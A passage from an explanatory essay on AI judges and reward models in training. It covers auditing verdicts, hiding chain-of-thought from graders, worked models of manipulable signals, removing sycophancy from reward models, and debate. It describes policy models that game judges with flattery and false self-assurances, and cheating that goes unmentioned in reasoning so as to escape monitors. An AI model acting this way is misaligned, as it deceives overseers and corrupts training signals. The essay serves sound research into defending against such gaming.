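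For most cues, it makes sense to audit only the verdicts the judge was unsure of. Cues changed 30% of the verdicts that decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. But emotional wording and citations on the better answer also changed confident verdicts, so some of the audited verdicts have to be chosen at random.

Auditors are human, and Hackenburg's participants could not tell accurate claims from false ones, so an audit by hurried readers would repeat the mistakes that the judge was meant to avoid. Auditors need time, search tools and answers with the policy model's assurances removed. This is practical because they read hundreds of answers instead of hundreds of thousands.

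### Reference answers and a narrower view

A judge that has a reference answer only needs to compare two texts. If the reference for the planet question names Venus and mentions its atmosphere, the judge can reject Mercury without knowing any astronomy. In Gunjal's clinical test, a reference answer alone produced most of the improvement that a full rubric did. Lukassen and colleagues cite a comparison in which Jev came within three points of the much more expensive GPT-6 on questions that could be judged from the text alone, but did worse on mathematics and code. A reference should allow more questions to be judged from the text alone. But a reference is no better than its author, and a judge may mark down a good answer that takes a different route.

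Developers can also withhold information that affects the judge's score but has no bearing on quality, such as the names of the models, the user's opinion and the answer's claims about itself. They can't withhold the order of the answers, since one has to come first, but they can show each pair in both orders and average the results, as Lee's team did. This doubles the number of judgments but removes position bias by construction. In Lukassen's test, it changed the accuracy of decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Emotional tone is harder to remove because it is part of the answer's wording.

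Many current models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. If the judge reads it too, training favors reasoning that looks good to the judge, and a model that cheats without mentioning it will outscore one that cheats and writes its plan down. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* that, under one of these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines leave the search for misconduct to a separate monitoring system, which can pause a training run.

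OpenAI has not always followed this recommendation itself. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed the company's analysis, graders accidentally had access to the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. A developer who adopts the rule still has to check what text each grader receives.

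## What is lost when influence is suppressed

Most remedies for influence activity lose some accuracy because they remove or ignore useful information. For example, a grader that never reads a model's step-by-step reasoning can't tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess. Rubrics also lose accuracy, since they leave out whatever their writers didn't think of.

### How far to trust a signal that answers can push

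Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the quality of an answer, s, measured so that the average answer has a quality of 0. The evaluator sees only a signal, such as how convincing the answer seems, and multiplies it by a weight:

estimate = w × (s + influence + noise)

An evaluator with w = 0 ignores the signal, and one with w = 1 takes it at face value. Training pushes harder on a signal that counts for more, so let influence equal k × w, where k measures how easily the policy model can push the signal. Unlike Powell's manager, this evaluator doesn't correct for influence. If quality has a variance of 1, noise has a variance of 0.25 and k is 1, the average squared error of the estimate is:

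error = (1 − w)² + 0.25w² + w⁴

The first term is the loss from trusting the signal too little, which makes good and bad answers look more alike than they are. The second is random error, and the third is the damage from influence.

| Weight | Too little trust | Chance error | Influence | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the signal) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
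| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 1 (face value) | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Without influence, the best weight would be 0.8 and the error would be 0.20. Once the answers change in response to that weight, the error rises to 0.61. An evaluator who commits to a weight of about 0.54 reduces the error to 0.37, the lowest possible in this setting.

Ignoring the signal is never best in this model, however easy the signal is to push. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 cuts the error from 1.00 to 0.81, and influence adds only 0.0001 to that error. A small weight gives the policy model little incentive to push, and any push that remains has little effect on the estimate. Even with k = 10, the best weight is 0.16, which gives an error of 0.78, compared with 1.00 when the signal is ignored.

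The result depends on the evaluator keeping to the chosen weight. With k = 10 and a weight of 0.8, the error is about 41. A human rater can't give confident wording a weight of exactly 16%, and an evaluator who can't move from 0.8 does better blind once k is above about 1.4. The model also leaves out wasted effort, which was Powell's reason for closing the door.

### Subtracting the average push

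An evaluator who knows that every answer has the same influence can subtract it. The third term then disappears, the best weight returns to 0.8, and the error returns to 0.20. In training, influence that raises every score equally also does no harm, because only differences between scores matter.

Influence is harder to correct for when answers differ in how much they try to sway the evaluator. In the planet example, the reply about Mercury flatters the user and the correction doesn't, so subtracting the average flattery from both leaves the Mercury reply just as far ahead. Suppose k still averages 1 but varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to their quality. After the evaluator subtracts the average, the remaining error is (1 − w)² + 0.25w² + w⁴, the same as before. The best weight is again 0.54, even though this evaluator corrects for everything that can be known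 in advance.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyze this problem in general. The *Journal of the European Economic Association* published the paper in 2022. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites by their text. Some owners put great effort into optimizing their pages for the ranking and others put in none, so a high score may reflect a good site or a determined owner. With no chance error, and with quality and skill at gaming equally varied and unrelated, the error is (1 − w)² + w⁴. They compare three ways of choosing the weight:

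| How the designer chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Use data from before anyone gamed the ranking | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refit to new data until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Using the weight from the old data is no more accurate than ignoring the websites' text. Refitting removes most of the error, but the new weight is too high. Lowering it slightly adds almost no error by itself, because the refitted weight already fits the data, and it reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. Milgrom and Roberts's firms gain from small changes to their promotion criteria for a similar reason.

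The designer has to keep the committed weight of 0.59 even though 0.74 looks better on the resulting data, because raising the weight invites more gaming. A developer who refits a reward model to new ratings every round faces the same problem, which is an argument for deliberately giving some cues less weight than the ratings support.

In this example, committing lowers the error only from 0.32 to 0.29. Frankel and Kartik show that the gain can be much larger when the lowest-quality participants are the best at gaming. They also show that the advice can reverse when the designer values gaming skill for its own sake. In this example, the best weight is higher than the refitted one if that skill makes up more than about 38% of what the designer is looking for. A developer who wants clear explanations is partly in this position, because some of the skill that makes a wrong answer convincing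 also makes a right one easy to follow.

### A limit on lobbying

An organization can also limit how much people may say. *Organizational Design and Management Accounting Change* (Matejka and De Waegenaere, 2000) studies a head office considering a new accounting system that would benefit one department and hurt another. Each department knows its own stake, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and head office knows only that range. Both departments can spend effort making their case, up to a limit that head office sets.

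The department with more at stake works harder, so head office can learn who has more at stake by seeing who made more effort. It introduces the system if the department in favor did, and tosses a coin if both reached the limit. A tighter limit saves effort but produces more coin tosses. Influence costs in the model are a constant times the square of the total effort. With that constant set to 1, the formulas give:

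| Limit on each department's effort | Average gain from the decision | Influence cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no lobbying) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.13 (about the best) | 0.099 | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| 0.25 | 0.146 | 0.108 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 (no effective limit) | 0.167 | 0.156 | 0.011 |

At the best limit, head office gives up about 40% of the gain from a fully informed decision and avoids about 70% of the influence cost. If just considering the change costs more than 0.054, head office should not ask the departments at all.

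A cap on the length of answers is a similar limit in training. It would probably reduce persuasion, as limits on length and speed did in Hackenburg's study, but it would also cut off answers that need the space. The comparison is loose, because effort in this model always reflects a real stake, whereas a policy model can argue at length for Mercury as easily as for Venus.

Suppressing influence can also discourage people from gathering evidence. Alonso and Câmara (2023), in *Organizing Data Analytics*, model an analyst who runs experiments and can then misreport the results at a cost. They find that encouraging informative experiments often conflicts with discouraging misreporting. Similarly, if a policy model gets no credit for citing a source, training no longer rewards it for looking one up.

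### Losing the correct suggestions too

The clearest measurement of an information cost comes from *One Bias After Another*, the study that removed a direction for agreement from five reward models' internal activity. It counted two kinds of change. A reward model caves when it would have picked the right answer alone but switches to the user's wrong suggestion. The user's suggestion helps when the reward model would have been wrong alone but picks the right answer because the user proposed it. These are the results on BigBench, a mixed collection of reasoning and knowledge tasks:

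| Reward model | Caves to a wrong suggestion, before → after | Helped by a right suggestion, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 68.7% → 64.6% | 41.2% → 34.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 54.5% → 30.2% | 65.9% → 26.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.5% → 17.7% | 35.9% → 16.0% |

Every reward model caved less and also gained less from correct suggestions, but the pattern did not hold on every set of questions. For the AllenAI model, the change was almost entirely a loss. On school mathematics, that model did even worse, caving more often while its help rate fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, two of the five models had slightly higher rates of both caving and help. In an unweighted average over all five models and four sets of questions, caving fell from 44% to 38% and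 help fell from 51% to 27%.

The value of that trade depends on how often users are right. With these averages, the intervention improves accuracy only if cases where the reward model is right and the user wrong are more than four times as common as the reverse. Suppose the reward model is right on its own 70% of the time. If users are right half the time, independently of the model, removing the direction lowers accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points. If users are right only 20% of the time, it raises accuracy by about the same amount. This calculation leaves out questions that the user and the reward model both get right or both get wrong.

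The same method did much less harm when used to remove other biases. Removing the direction for length raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on padded correct answers to mathematics problems from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones stayed at about 81%. Padding is unrelated to whether the arithmetic is right, so the reward model lost nothing by ignoring it. But a user's suggestion often does contain information, and the researchers conclude that the reward models represent agreement and useful signals in much the same way.

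Partial removal can also work better than full removal, as the worked model would predict. In the AllenAI model, removing the directions for stated confidence at half strength raised the correlation between the confidence level the model favored and the answer's correctness from 0.27 to 0.33. Removing them completely lowered it to 0.10. In the Skywork-Llama model, full removal eliminated much of the correlation, but half-strength removal did no harm.

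### Arguments that help the evaluator

Arguments can mislead raters, but they can also help raters find mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write criticisms of summaries. People who read the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did the same for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these false bugs than the critic did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

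Debate gives a judge two opposing arguments instead of one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a reading task much like Wen's, but the judges could not see the story. Two models that could see it argued for different answers, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and model judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%. A rule against all argument would have left the judges close to the lower figures.

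The researchers also selected the debaters for persuasiveness, and the judges became more accurate. In Wen's reading experiment, training a single model for approval made its wrong answers more convincing. The results probably differ because a debater's opponent gains by pointing out a false step, and the verified quotations gave judges something to check. On the planet question, a reply that stresses Mercury's closeness to the Sun is persuasive alone, but much less so beside one that explains why Venus is hotter. Matejka and De Waegenaere's head office similarly learns from two departments with opposing interests, and would learn little from one.

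Debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) found that debate always beat hearing from a single adviser who might have been told to defend the wrong answer. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when only the debaters had read the relevant text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025), people with strong prior beliefs judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI systems argued opposite sides than after talking to one.

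Most of these studies measure how well judges decide but don't train a policy model on the decisions. They give developers a reason to delete bare assertions and keep arguments, preferably with the opposing argument alongside. They don't show that this would still work after long training against the same judges.

### When the user's context is the point

Some of what users reveal about themselves should change the answer. Suppose someone asks, "Which painkiller should I take for a headache? I'm on warfarin, and I think ibuprofen is the safer choice." Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, a blood thinner. An evaluator who sees only the first sentence might well give ibuprofen a good score. The question, as rewritten for the evaluator, should leave out the user's opinion of ibuprofen but keep the fact that they take warfarin.

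Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as validating a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction or resistance, so agreeing with a correct claim or respecting a real preference doesn't count. Their grader first classifies the user's claim, for example as valid, contested, unsupported or a matter of faith, and then rates how far the response goes along with it. The grader matched the majority verdict of three human labellers on 92% of 299 responses.

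In the data from Bai's team, the more validating response led by 14.5 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim and by 15.1 points for valid claims about the user's own actions or work, but by only 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. A penalty on all agreement would therefore fall largely on cases where raters had good reason to agree. The researchers' measure of inappropriate agreement also doesn't count responses that dispute a valid claim, so a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score. A developer who uses such a measure also needs to count needless contradiction.

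Including supportive values in a rubric involves a similar trade-off. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a model judge favor sycophancy, including empathy and supportiveness. They trained a three-billion-parameter model with rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed each one. After 1,000 training steps, rubrics that emphasized the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that suppressed them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Three points is a small increase to accept for an assistant that responds kindly to someone in distress, especially since the researchers chose these values because they looked risky.

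Blinding has a measurable price on the planet question as well, because the evaluator no longer sees the user's reason for guessing Mercury. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user 25% of the time, gives a bare correction 37.5% of the time, and gives a correction that answers the user's reason the other 37.5%. An evaluator who sees the user's remark adds 0.5 for agreeing and 0.5 for answering the reason. One who doesn't see it adds nothing for either. With β = 4, training gives:

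| Evaluation | Agrees about Mercury | Bare correction | Correction that answers the user's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator sees the remark | 37% | 7.5% | 55.5% |
| Evaluator is blind to it | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Blind check of correctness, then a second score with the remark in view | Under 1% | 12% | 88% |

Blinding reduces agreement, but it also removes the reward for the more useful correction. The last row uses two evaluators. The first sees only the neutral question and gives 1 point for naming Venus. The second sees the whole message and adds 0.5 for answering the user's reason, but only if the answer passed the first check. A wrong answer therefore can't earn points by agreeing with the user. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement, and it works only where the first evaluator can recognize a wrong answer without the user's context, which isn't the case for the painkiller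 question because that evaluator would need to know about the warfarin.

### A rule for choosing what to hide

Frankel and Kartik suggest giving less weight to data that people can easily manipulate. In their example, a credit score should rely relatively more on the length of a borrower's credit history, and less on the share of available credit in use, if the length is harder to manipulate. The worked model extends this to whether to show a cue at all. The table below uses a noise variance of 0.25 for a cue that predicts quality well and 10 for one that predicts it poorly. It sets k to 0.1 for a cue that is hard to fake and 10 for one that is easy to fake. Hiding the cue always gives an error of 1.00.

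| Predicts quality | Faking it | Best weight | Error at the best weight | Error at a weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | Hard | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Well | Easy | 0.16 | 0.78 | 41 |
| Poorly | Hard | 0.09 | 0.91 | 6.4 |
| Poorly | Easy | 0.08 | 0.91 | 47 |

A developer should always show the evaluator a cue that predicts quality well and is hard to fake. If a formula combines the scores, the developer can give any other cue a small fixed weight and gain a little accuracy. If a rater or a model judge reads such a cue as part of the text, the developer can't set its weight, and hiding it is safer. Hiding it loses at most 0.22 in this table, while an evaluator who trusts the cue too much can lose far more.

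Applied to the cues in this example, the rule gives:

| Cue | Predicts quality | Faking it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches a reliable key | Very well | Hard | Show it and give it full weight |
| Source that a program has opened and checked | Fairly well | Hard | Show it |
| Reasons the evaluator can weigh | Fairly well | Easier as training continues | Show them, with the opposing reasons |
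| "I have checked this" | Poorly | Free | Delete it, and check it against a record of what the model did |
| User's opinion about the answer | As well as users know the subject | Free, since the model only has to repeat it | Hide it from whoever judges correctness |
| User's circumstances, such as taking warfarin | Not by themselves, but they determine which answer is good | The model can't change them | Show them |

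Developers can estimate both properties. On questions with known answers, they can compare how often the evaluator picks the right answer with and without the cue. They can then run a short round of training and count how often the cue appears in wrong answers before and after. Suppose that before training, answers with a web link are right 80% of the time and answers without one 60% of the time. If training puts a link in nearly every answer, right or wrong, the link no longer predicts whether an answer is right. A developer who measured it only once would still be rewarding it.
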